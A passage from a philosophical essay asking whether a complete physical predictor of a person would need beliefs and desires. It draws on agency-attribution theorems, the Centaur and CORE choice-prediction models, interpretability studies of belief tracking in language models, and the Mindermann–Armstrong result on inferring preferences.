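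Their framework also allows some odd attributions to sensible agents. Imagine a man who has left home and thinks it 90% likely that he switched the oven off. If he cares only about the oven being off, and going back is no trouble, he will go back, since his actions matter only if the oven is still on. The framework lets us say he believes the oven *is* on. His behaviour fits that belief as well as it fits a small doubt, so we can't tell from his behaviour alone which he has.

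McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to the comparison between agents and devices. If every system is an agent for some goal, we can't pick out agents as a special class by watching how systems behave. The challenge succeeds against anyone who treats all goals equally, but it is weaker against Orseau and colleagues, who can give the stone's peculiar goal almost no weight because stating it takes as many bits as listing the stone's movements. McGregor and colleagues concede that their own framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better.

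A more promising way to exclude the stone is to look at how much the attributed beliefs change. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a system keeps things within some desired range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. This applies even to a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one internal state, so the beliefs we attribute to it never change. A detective's state changes with each clue, and so do the beliefs we attribute to the detective. Virgo and colleagues let the observer decide what the system is, what it is trying to do and how, but they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. A full description of the physics would only make it easier to see that the detective's states, unlike the doorstop's, track the case.

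Someone still has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper, argues that this choice and others like it are arbitrary, and that the same system can contain an agent under one choice of variables and none under another. A Martian who sees only particles would have to make such choices before applying any of these tests.

The consistency test is also too strict for real people. Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating and the best possible action, so Smith would fail as soon as he bit into the chocolate, unless we attributed to him a stranger goal than the ones he has. In machines with finitely many states, a non-trivial interpretation of the 2021 kind can exist only if some changes of state are impossible. If random disturbances could take a brain from any state to any other, however rarely, the exact test would let us attribute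 only trivial beliefs to it. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover approximate reasoning. The test shows that physical states can carry beliefs even when we know all the physical facts, but unless someone extends the definition, we can't use it to show that human brain states do.

### The scientist and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley ask whether physics alone would lead their ultra-scientist, who has no concepts of mind to apply to other things, to something like beliefs. Psychologists use the Sally–Anne test with young children. Sally puts a marble in a box and goes away, Anne moves it to another box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The ultra-scientist can neither pass nor fail this test, because she doesn't understand the question. "Look for" isn't a physical notion.

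She experiments on a blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged slope and drops out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart within five seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the ball's chute by then. It never exceeds a certain speed. She wants to know which side of the midline the blob will be on after three seconds. She has no data about its path, so she uses temporal interpolation, working back from where it is likely to end up. If the ball is going to drop from the left-hand chute, the blob must already be on the left at three seconds to get under it in the remaining two without exceeding its top speed.

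So far she has used an outcome as we would use a goal, but she hasn't needed anything like a belief. The ball might just be pulling the blob along, as a magnet would.

The slope is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum chamber, and the box shuts soon after the ball sets off. Once it has shut, she turns on a magnetic field inside, which diverts the ball from the first chute to the second. Nothing inside the closed box can affect the blob, so it must move as it would have without the field. She therefore correctly predicts that it will head for the first chute, although its record alone would have led her to expect it under the second.

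To make this prediction, she had to imagine that the ball was still heading for the first chute, though it wasn't, and ask what would put the blob under the ball in that case. The imagined situation functions as a belief, and being under the ball functions as a goal. She inferred both from facts about speed, distance and shielding.

To avoid attributing beliefs too widely, McGregor and Chrisley require that reasoning from the outcome be the most practical way to predict the system. Without this condition, one could say that a heating timer that warms the house at six each morning, even on the day after the family has gone on holiday, believes they are still at home. But the timer is easier to predict from the rule that it comes on at six. The blob meets the condition because the slope is so complicated that the releases leading to each chute form a long list with no visible order.

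But the most practical description depends on who is predicting. McGregor and Chrisley say that if the scientist knew the blob's internal mechanism, she could perhaps calculate its position step by step, and they deliberately draw no conclusion about whether the blob itself has beliefs. So as she learns more, she no longer has to use belief-like states. Her discovery still holds, though, because the blob still heads for where the ball would have come out, and any correct account of its mechanism has to reproduce this. Something about the blob, even if only the direction in which it is already moving, must carry information about where the ball was going before the box shut. If she took the blob apart, she would have a good reason to look for that information.

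### When a brain-level model overtakes

How much would an observer have to know before the agent description of a *person* lost the contest with devices? Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a brain-level description of the woman in the kitchen takes 10^14 bits more to state than a description of her as an agent. (That is about one bit per synapse, on a low estimate of how many she has.) Suppose also that it predicts each of her actions half a bit better. After *n* actions, the agent description is ahead by

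10^14 − n/2 bits.

The brain-level description therefore catches up after 2 × 10^14 actions. If she did something every second for eighty years, she would perform about 2.5 × 10^9 actions, so reaching that point would take her about 80,000 lifetimes.

A larger advantage per action won't change this much. To catch up within one lifetime, the brain-level description would have to gain 40,000 bits on every action, but picking out one action from a thousand equally likely ones takes only ten bits. Finer data or prior knowledge of brains would matter more. A detailed film of her movements contains far more than ten bits a second, most of which her beliefs and desires don't predict, so finer data favour the brain-level description. And if the predictor had already learnt from other people how brains are generally wired, it would have to add only what is specific to her. If that took 10^9 bits,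 the brain-level description would overtake the one based on beliefs and desires after 2 × 10^9 actions, when she was in her sixties.

All these figures are for a predictor that has only her behaviour as evidence and must in effect guess her brain from it. The 10^14 bits measured how unlikely her particular brain was before it was scanned, and a scan leaves little to guess. The scan may itself be 10^14 bits long, but it is evidence, like the record of what she has seen and heard, and evidence doesn't count towards the length of either description. The brain-level description now needs only a general account of how neurons work and some corrections for errors in the scan. If these take no more bits than the agent description, the brain-level description is the better one from the first action.

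Orseau and colleagues' test would therefore classify the woman as a device for a neural-level predictor with a good scan, but as an agent for her neighbours, who could not live long enough to gather the evidence needed to reverse that result. Neither is mistaken, because the test depends on what the observer knows.

The machine's advantage may not last, however. A scan records a brain at one moment. Its errors may grow as the simulation runs, and it leaves out the world around her. The brain-level description might be far better for predicting her next second but useless for next month, when "she wants to finish her degree" would still help a good deal in predicting where she will be. The same machine could then correctly treat her as a device over the next second and as an agent over the next month.

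### Whether the losing description is false

The scan drives the formula's "probability" that the woman is an agent towards zero, but this doesn't show that she isn't one. Bayes' rule is for comparing hypotheses that exclude one another, and describing her as a mechanism doesn't exclude describing her as an agent. Orseau and colleagues write that every physical system can be described either way, and that their number measures how much sense it makes to use one description or the other. McGregor and colleagues say more explicitly that the mechanical account and the account in terms of goals explain the same behaviour without competing. For example, AlphaGo's engineers can compute its next move from its weights, even though the move can also be explained as one that tends to win.

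*Can AI systems have free will?*, a 2026 paper that takes up Dennett's criterion, argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explaining it, this is good evidence that the system is one, even if we know its algorithm. That seems right when the agent description predicts better than the alternatives. When a scan predicts better, the evidence from the agent description's earlier successes remains, because the scan doesn't make the neighbours' predictions any less accurate.

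Knowledge of the mechanism can also refute an agent description in another way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also from 2026, warns that behaviour can easily mislead, since a system may act like an agent although its internal processes are entirely different. Suppose the machine runs its model of the woman again, but this time she sees somebody pour the last of the milk down the sink. If she still walks to the fridge and reaches for the carton exactly as before, her neighbours were wrong to say that she went because she believed there was milk in it. If she picks up her keys and goes to the shop instead, the machine has confirmed their explanation, even though it calculated only the activity of neurons.

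## What existing predictors of people and brains use

Researchers have trained models to predict what people will choose, what text comes next and how neurons will fire, and have begun to look inside them. None of these models is a complete physical predictor of a person. A model trained for accuracy might not need beliefs and desires if they only make up for missing information. But if Dennett is right that they give the shortest description of what people do, something like them should appear in any predictor that has to be compact, even if nobody built them in.

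### Ten million choices

The best-known predictor of human choices is Centaur, a retrained language model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Its developers wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain English transcripts, containing 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between slot machines B and C, and the transcript lists each button pressed and the points won. The developers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They left these unchanged and trained a set of additional parameters 0.15% as large. They trained Centaur to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions.

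The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the actual choice. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments scored 0.56, or about 57%, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Centaur also predicted behavior in some experiments that were not in its training data. With three slot machines instead of two, for example, it scored 0.42, while the psychologists' model scored 0.98.

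None of this shows which variables Centaur uses, and Binz and colleagues leave that question to later work. But they used Centaur to find a simpler model for one experiment, in which people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, read the transcripts and suggested that people counted the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, then replaced the rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting positive ratings and following the most reliable expert. On a measure that penalises both errors and extra parameters, the first rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the revised rule 71.7 (lower is better). So a rule on which people prefer products recommended by more experts, and by better ones, predicted the choices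 as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. This fits Dennett's view, although few human decisions are as simple as this one.

Critics deny that Centaur tells us much about how people think. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, say that it behaves wildly implausibly when given absurd instructions, and that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Their best argument is that the method can't explain why we are as we are, because it rules nothing out and would also fit creatures quite unlike us. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could probably learn to reproduce data in which they did.

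This is a good objection to treating Centaur as a theory, but training on behaviour can still reveal something about mechanisms. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to reproduce the characteristic errors that humans and animals make in a cognitive task. The networks' activity matched qualitative features of recordings from macaque brains.

Another complaint is that Centaur may make little use of the details of the experiments. People often repeat themselves, so a model can predict them fairly well from their earlier choices alone. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller models that they had trained on the same data. They replaced the details of what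 participants saw and what happened after each choice with generic wording, but kept the choices. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learnt and did worse than chance. These models therefore also need information about what the participant was choosing between and how earlier choices turned out.

### A much smaller predictor

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, a model with only 452,608 parameters that was trained only on transcripts of experiments. On choices by new participants, CORE scored 0.44 and Centaur scored 0.65, but Centaur had been trained on an earlier and smaller collection of experiments. A fairer comparison is with a standard network of similar design trained on the same data as CORE, which scored 0.55.

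CORE consists of six layers of memory. Leaving out some detail, each layer updates its memory H at step *t* by the rule

H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + β_t (x_t − x̂_t) k_tᵀ.

Here x_t is the layer's input, x̂_t is its memory's prediction of that input, and k_t is the key under which the layer stores the difference between the two. α_t sets how much of the old memory the layer keeps, and the learning rate β_t sets how heavily it weights the new difference.

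No variable in this rule is called a belief or a desire. But in experiments made up of separate games, one component's learning rate fell during a game in 15 of 17 cases, as it should when someone becomes surer of the answer. Another component retained memories for longer as a game went on, then for a much shorter time when a new game began. A memory that changes in response to errors, becomes more stable as evidence accumulates and partly clears when the situation changes serves many of the functions of a belief about which slot machine pays best. However, Binz and Schulz designed CORE around memory and prediction errors, so these features did not emerge on their own.

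CORE has little need for a variable for desire, because the experimenters tell participants to win as many points as they can, and the transcripts include these instructions. If nearly everyone wants the same thing, what they want can't help predict how their choices differ. A laboratory game is therefore a poor test of whether a predictor of human life could do without desires.

The results faintly suggest that a complete physical predictor could not do without beliefs and desires. When Binz and Schulz ran CORE as a simulated participant, it reproduced 21 of 22 known effects in exploration and learning from reward, but only four of six in planning and seven of twelve in language and social judgement. They point out that CORE has no mechanism for planning and no information about life outside the laboratory. We would also expect predictions about planning, language and social judgement to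 depend most on what people want and how they think they can get it, but eighteen effects are too few to establish much.

Other researchers have built predictors without terms for beliefs or desires. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports networks, often with just one to four units, that learn to predict an individual's choices in simple games with rewards. They predicted choices better than the classical models did on eight datasets from animals and humans. When the researchers plotted how the units changed after each choice and reward, they found patterns they describe as the updating of values.

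So a network can develop something that resembles how much an animal wants an option without being trained on any text. But this resemblance is easy to produce. To predict which of two levers a rat will press, a network needs some number that is higher when the rat is more likely to press the left one. If rats tend to repeat rewarded presses, that number will rise after the rat is rewarded for pressing left, whether or not it should be called a desire.

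### What language models track in stories

Stories are a better test because their characters want different things and are wrong about different things. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models keep track of what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. If asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, it should answer "coffee".

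The researchers ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct on pairs of stories, copied some of its internal activity from one run into the other, and watched how its answer changed. In one experiment, the correct answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. The other story had new drinks and reversed the order of the characters, so its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied activity from layers after 56 into the run on the original story, the model's answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied activity from layers 34 to 52, it changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

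The wrong answer shows that the middle layers held a pointer meaning roughly "the drink that came first", and not yet the drink itself. In the original story, that pointer leads to the beer. Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a lookback. While reading, the model stores a label next to a piece of information, and it later uses a copy of the label to fetch that information. They also found that the model represents who can see whom. When they copied the activity for a sentence about what Bob could see, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink he would have seen.

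These interventions matter because a variable that researchers can read from a model may have no effect on its output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against inferring that a representation controls a model's output because it can be decoded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, comes close to this mistake. It describes a study in which simple decoders could separately read what a character believed and what the reader knew, and it infers that these representations affect behaviour because the decoders also worked on other tasks. Success on other tasks shows only that the representations can be read there too. The conclusion is probably right anyway, since Prakash and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing such representations greatly altered the models' answers.

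### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Even a variable that controls a model's answer may not represent belief specifically. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) gave a model three versions of a task. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice will go to find it. In the second, a photographer takes a picture before the truck moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows the truck. The third is a few lines of Python code in which one variable either keeps an old value or changes along with another.

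The researchers tested each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads in the middle layers responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable was out of date, and later heads retrieved the answer. Largely the same middle heads did this in all three versions. The researchers then measured the difference in the heads' activity between up-to-date and outdated photographs, and added it to the heads while the model processed the text about Alice. This shifted the model's answer slightly more than adding the corresponding difference for beliefs did. The difference for Python code had about three quarters of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Applying the difference for beliefs to code produced about a third of the full effect.

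*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reports a similar result for sentences such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other versions replaced the painting with a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation or somebody's belief. A small part of the model's activity determined which colour it would report, and a part identified using one kind of context also controlled the answer in the others, including belief.

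A belief that has become false is outdated information, so it is hardly surprising that one mechanism can handle both, and this does not show that these models fail to represent beliefs. Alice's belief differs from a photograph because she acts on it, in a way that depends on what she wants. If she wants tacos, she will drive to Elm Avenue, but if she owes Bob money, she may take another road.

Researchers could test this reading by changing the variable for where Alice thinks the truck is, then checking whether her predicted route now leads to the new place when she wants tacos and away from it when she is avoiding Bob. If so, the variable would be functioning as a belief. If the change affected only the model's answers about what Alice *thinks*, and not her predicted route, that would be strong evidence against the reading. Sahin and colleagues say that their results do not address how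 models infer desires, and Prakash and colleagues used stories with questions only about beliefs.

Evidence that the variable works only in simple stories with familiar wording would also count against the reading. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of the model Prakash and colleagues studied, did not correctly answer any of the questions about deliberately difficult stories. Newer models may well do better, but these studies examined the internals of models from about that generation.

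### The alchemist's notebook

Language models first learn to predict text, and most are then trained further to act as assistants. The belief variables don't seem to depend on this further training. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that heads for tracking beliefs emerge gradually while a model is learning to predict text, and Pythia, one of the models that Steele and colleagues tested, never had the further training. That training may even make a model worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that it consistently reduces how well models match human behaviour in experiments.

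So models that learn only to predict do form variables for what characters believe. But these models predict text, and people who write about other people constantly mention what those people think and want. A model can hardly predict the words after "Alice thought the truck was still on" without keeping track of what Alice thought. A model trained on alchemists' notebooks would need variables for the spirits that alchemists believed were in their metals, and finding those variables would be no evidence that metals contain spirits. An eliminativist such as Churchland, who compared belief-desire psychology to alchemy, can argue that finding variables for beliefs is likewise no evidence that people have beliefs.

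The comparison isn't entirely fair, because text also records what people did. If belief-desire talk were as poor a guide to people as alchemy was to metals, it might help a model predict the characters' words but not their actions. However, we can't settle this by studying only models that learnt from text. Centaur is one of these models, because it inherits everything Llama learnt. Even CORE's input includes instructions that give people a goal.

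### Predicting from neurons

*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* (2025) describes models fitted to recordings of neurons, which contain no words. The neurons were in an area of two monkeys' brains that helps to prepare movements, and the models had no access to the monkeys' choices. In each model, the firing of the neurons reflects a hidden quantity that changes during a trial until it reaches a boundary. The researchers used which boundary it reached to predict the choice. Models of groups of neurons were right about 90% of the time for one monkey and 73% for the other, where guessing would give 50%.

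This comes closer than any language model to showing that a mental variable can appear in a predictor of brains. But the researchers built the hidden quantity and the boundaries into the model, and they read off the choice at the moment the monkey responded. At best they found an intention. The model doesn't separate what the monkey thought it had seen from what it wanted to get.

A model that predicts neurons may also discard information that matters for behaviour. Small corrections to a hand movement change it substantially, but *BAND* (2025) suggests that they account for little of the variation in neural activity, so models fitted to neurons alone would probably treat them as noise. The paper reports that capturing the corrections required training on behaviour as well. The size of the model matters too. In *Exploring the suitability of piecewise-linear dynamical system models for cognitive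 neural dynamics* (2025), models that summarised monkeys' neural activity in two to four numbers revealed almost nothing about an upcoming choice until the monkey was about to report it, while models that used more numbers did better.

Whether the machine in the kitchen would represent the woman's wants may therefore depend on whether its builders reward it for predicting every neuron's voltage or where she will go.

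Many decoders find values and beliefs in the brain, but often because researchers put those terms in the training labels. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, researchers used a model of rats' behaviour to estimate how much value a rat attached to switching to a new patch, then trained a decoder to read this estimate from the rat's neurons. *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (2025) describes a decoder that extracts "value signals" from monkeys' neurons to learn what the monkeys prefer. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) applies the method to an artificial network, with decoders trained on the beliefs that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have.

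The decoders could have failed, so their success shows that the activity carries information corresponding to a value or a belief. But they were trained to output these labels, so this doesn't show whether a predictor without such labels would have arrived at values or beliefs.

Predictors of human brain activity can also use models trained on text. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people playing a game and of five people reading a thousand short sentences. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, and for the game it did far better than the variables of a conventional psychological model. But if researchers found a variable for belief in such a predictor, it could have come from the language model rather than the scans.

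Neuroscience has occasionally produced the kind of brief description that Churchland hopes for. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* cites David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, which led to a general account of how brains build up complex features from simple ones. According to the article, AI models can predict such data, but it is still people who condense the data into an account that can be taught and applied elsewhere.

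### How close anyone is to copying a brain

The most direct way to build the machine in the kitchen would be to copy the woman's brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal dynamics. Even a minimal brain emulation has to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections and work at the timescale on which they fire.

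According to the State of Brain Emulation Report, no one has yet recorded the full brain of any organism neuron by neuron, and the main obstacle to emulation is data, not computers or algorithms. The report describes faithful models of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies, as increasingly plausible and perhaps possible within the decade. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. The cost of mapping connections has fallen from around $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may reach $1 by 2030, but a human map would still cost something like $100 billion at that price. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

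Maps of connections are also advancing faster than recordings of activity, so *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* calls for better ways to infer what neurons and synapses do from their structure and molecules. It also recommends judging a model's faithfulness by testing how well the model predicts neural activity, behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances.

A brain emulation, like the Laplacean predictor, does not need to summarise, so it would not by itself show whether prediction can do without belief and desire. To find that out, we would need to study a predictor that learns from neural data and has too little capacity to retain all of it.

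### An experiment without text

Researchers could run a first version of the right experiment on animals. Humans would be less suitable because they learn to talk about beliefs and desires, and their brains presumably represent what they have learnt. Even if the predictor were given no text, a variable for belief found in human brain recordings might reflect only that way of talking.

Suppose a rat watches an experimenter put food into one of two boxes. On some trials the experimenter then moves the food to the other box, either in full view or out of sight. There are two kinds of food, and before some sessions the rat eats as much as it likes of one of them, so that it no longer wants any. What the rat takes to be the case and what it wants then vary independently. The experiment would go as follows:

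1. Record from as many neurons as possible, and train a network to predict the rat's later neural activity and movements from its earlier activity. Give the network no text and no labels for what the rat saw or wanted, and make it too small to store everything.
2. After training, look for a variable that follows where the rat last saw the food and not where the food is, and another that follows how much the rat wants it. This step does require labels, but they can no longer influence what the network learnt. The variables should also work for boxes and foods that the researchers did not use to find them.
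3. Change only the variable for location. The network should now send a hungry rat to the other box, but make little difference to a rat that has had enough of that food. Changing only the variable for wanting should affect whether the rat goes and not which box it goes to.
4. Compare these predictions with what real rats do when they see the food move or have just eaten their fill.

The last step guards against a network that has separate variables but is wrong about rats. The researchers should also repeat the search on networks trained on scrambled recordings. If they found "beliefs" there too, the "beliefs" would be artifacts of the search.

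If the network passed, it would have developed something that works like belief and desire without anyone building it in. If it predicted new situations just as well but contained nothing that could be changed in these ways, Churchland would have his first good example of a successful predictor that divides up the causes of behaviour differently from us. The researchers could then train larger networks on finer recordings. If the two variables were clear in small networks but no longer distinct in large ones, that would support Nozick's suspicion that predictors need them only when they can't track everything else.

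## Why perfect prediction does not settle what a person wants

A machine with a complete model of Smith, who is allergic to chocolate, can predict that he will buy a chocolate bar, eat it, get hives, and say he wishes he hadn't eaten it. It can also work out what he would have done if the bar had cost twice as much, or if his doctor had phoned him that morning. These predictions don't settle whether the machine should help him by giving him the bar or by hiding it.

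The AI researcher Paul Christiano has posed a general version of this problem, in which we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the practical difficulties of watching people and processing the data, but he thinks it remains wide open.

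The table doesn't separate Smith's wishes from his errors. A machine that copied Smith would buy the chocolate as reliably as he does, and to do better it would have to identify which of his actions to improve on. Christiano points out that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets us imitate that person, though more accurate models are usually better in machine learning. We also need a model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

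For narrow tasks, a crude model of human error is enough. We can assume, for example, that drivers want to reach their destination and sometimes make mistakes. Christiano doubts that this approach would work for designing a city or running a company. He also considers asking what the human brain is optimising, but expects that the most likely principled answer is something like "reproductive success", and few people would want a machine to run their lives on that basis.

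### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a formal version of this difficulty. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R represents what the person wants by assigning each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so p(R) = π. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows π perfectly and must infer p and R from it.

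Here are four ways to do this for Smith's decision at the checkout.

| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for not buying | What Smith does | How to help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | −1 | Buys | Hand him the bar |
| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 1 | Buys | Hide the bar |
| Indifferent: buys whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Buys | Nothing helps or harms |
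| Impulsive: picks whatever tastes better | −1 | 1 | Buys | Hide the bar |

Watching Smith in more situations won't tell the rational planner from the anti-rational one. For any planner p, define its opposite −p as the planner that does with R what p does with −R. If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

So a Smith who skilfully pursues what he wants will behave identically in every situation to a Smith with the opposite desires who unfailingly pursues what he doesn't want. The indifferent planner also fits everything Smith does, because we can define it as following his policy whatever the rewards are.

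The indifferent planner also proves the general result. For any policy, a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy connects it to every reward function. Smith's complete behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, including ones on which he wants chocolate, hives, or the shop to burn down. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a "no free lunch" result and compare it to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

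Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour, a field called inverse reinforcement learning, already knew of a milder ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that it remains even when we have unlimited data and know that the person plans almost rationally. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to each situation s, and let γ, which is less than one, be the factor by which the person discounts each later step. We can then add

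Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next situation and E is the expected value. What we subtract at one step we add back at the next, so every plan gains the same total and the best plan stays the best.

This ambiguity is manageable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if we watch someone in environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, the reward we infer will carry over to new environments, even if we can't determine it exactly. But we can't tell Smith from his reversed twin this way, however varied the environments are.

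### Whether the simplest account is the right one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't pick out the right pair. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit Smith can compute his policy by applying one to the other. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
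2. Given that program, a few extra instructions are enough to build a useless pair. One example is the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Another gives Smith a reward of 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. The useless pairs are therefore within a few bits of the shortest possible pair.
4. Reversing the signs in a sensible pair also takes only a few bits. So the account on which Smith wants the opposite of what he really wants is about as simple as the sensible one.

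(All this assumes a programming language that can express such operations briefly. In a language built for the purpose, the sensible pair could be a single character.)

The reversed account of what a person wants need not be longer than the usual one, so comparing their lengths may not decide between them. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely, but the two accounts may not differ by even one bit. An engineer can write a program that maximises a reward or one that minimises a penalty, and the two can be equally long and do exactly the same thing. If the shortest program for Smith contains a number that is high for chocolate, we can't tell from the program's length whether the number measures something he seeks or something he can't manage to avoid.

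The same trick works in physics, so one might object that the argument proves too much. We could say that the universe began as a void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens afterwards. A physicist with this silly theory would still get every prediction right, but an AI that helps Smith acts on the reward function itself, so a silly way of dividing him up will lead it to do silly or terrible things.

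Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible account is longer than the useless ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account must include how far each of Smith's actions falls short of his wants, which is more information than predicting the actions requires. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of what people want would have to specify exactly how much of each price is bias. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

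This doesn't prove the conjecture. The shortest program that reproduces Smith may work by representing what he wants and how he pursues it, much as Dennett would bet. In that case the program would already contain most of the information about his biases, and the useless pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one because they would need the same program plus a few instructions. But nobody knows whether the shortest program is like that. It might have dozens of parts, none of which is clearly a want or a piece of planning. Either way, the reversed account would be about as short as the sensible one.

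Assuming that people usually choose what they want seems enough to exclude the reversed account. This assumption adds only a single bit of information, but we can't get that bit from the data, however much we have. Even with the assumption, we can't tell whether Smith is rational or impulsive, and the two possibilities call for opposite kinds of help.

### Looking inside the brain

The theorem concerns an observer who knows only what Smith does. A neural-level predictor also has information about how his brain produces that behaviour, which should help. If the predictor found a brain state that tracked how good the chocolate would taste and drove his hand towards it, the indifferent planner would be a bad description of the mechanism. The predictor could also check whether anything in his brain compares the options and then picks the worst.

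The predictor would probably find at least two relevant states in Smith, one that pushes him towards the chocolate bar and one, connected with his memory of the hives, that pushes him away. The first state prevails. We could say that he wants the chocolate more than he fears the hives, or that he wants to stay well but a craving overrides that. Both descriptions fit the same neural activity. Decoding "value" from monkeys' neurons doesn't settle which is right, because the researchers chose in advance what to call value.

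Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, describes the task as starting from the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Decision theory seemed to offer a way to do this. If a person's preferences are consistent enough, a theorem lets us calculate from them how strongly that person believes and desires various things.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that this approach fails for Karla, a counterpart of Karl, even if the interpreter knows every physical truth about her. The existing theorems either leave several interpretations open, or don't apply to ordinary people, or need information that the interpreter can't get from physics. For example, they start from preferences, but Karla's preference for tea over coffee is itself a state of mind, and the interpreter can observe only a hand moving towards a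 cup. Telling the interpreter to be charitable doesn't help enough, since three people with different desires and beliefs would give three different charitable readings of Karla.

If we ask Smith, he will say he wishes he hadn't eaten the bar. But the machine had already predicted that answer, which is as much a part of his policy as the purchase. Treating the answer as evidence of what he wants requires assuming that his regrets are a better guide than his purchases. That assumption is often sensible, but people also express regret because others expect it.

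### Whether wanting is a fact about the person

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong 2019) quotes and answers a comment by a forum user called Veedrac, who objects that the theorem compares formulas and not people. Simplicity may fail to distinguish p with R from −p with −R, but it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome "nega-competently". Someone who hates chocolate and is so bad at avoiding it that he always ends up eating it does sound much stranger than Smith.

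Both formulas in the theorem describe the same person, Smith, with the same neurons, so we cannot use simplicity to reject one of them as describing an odder creature. Veedrac's objection would be correct if it were about two people with different brains, whom a scan could tell apart.

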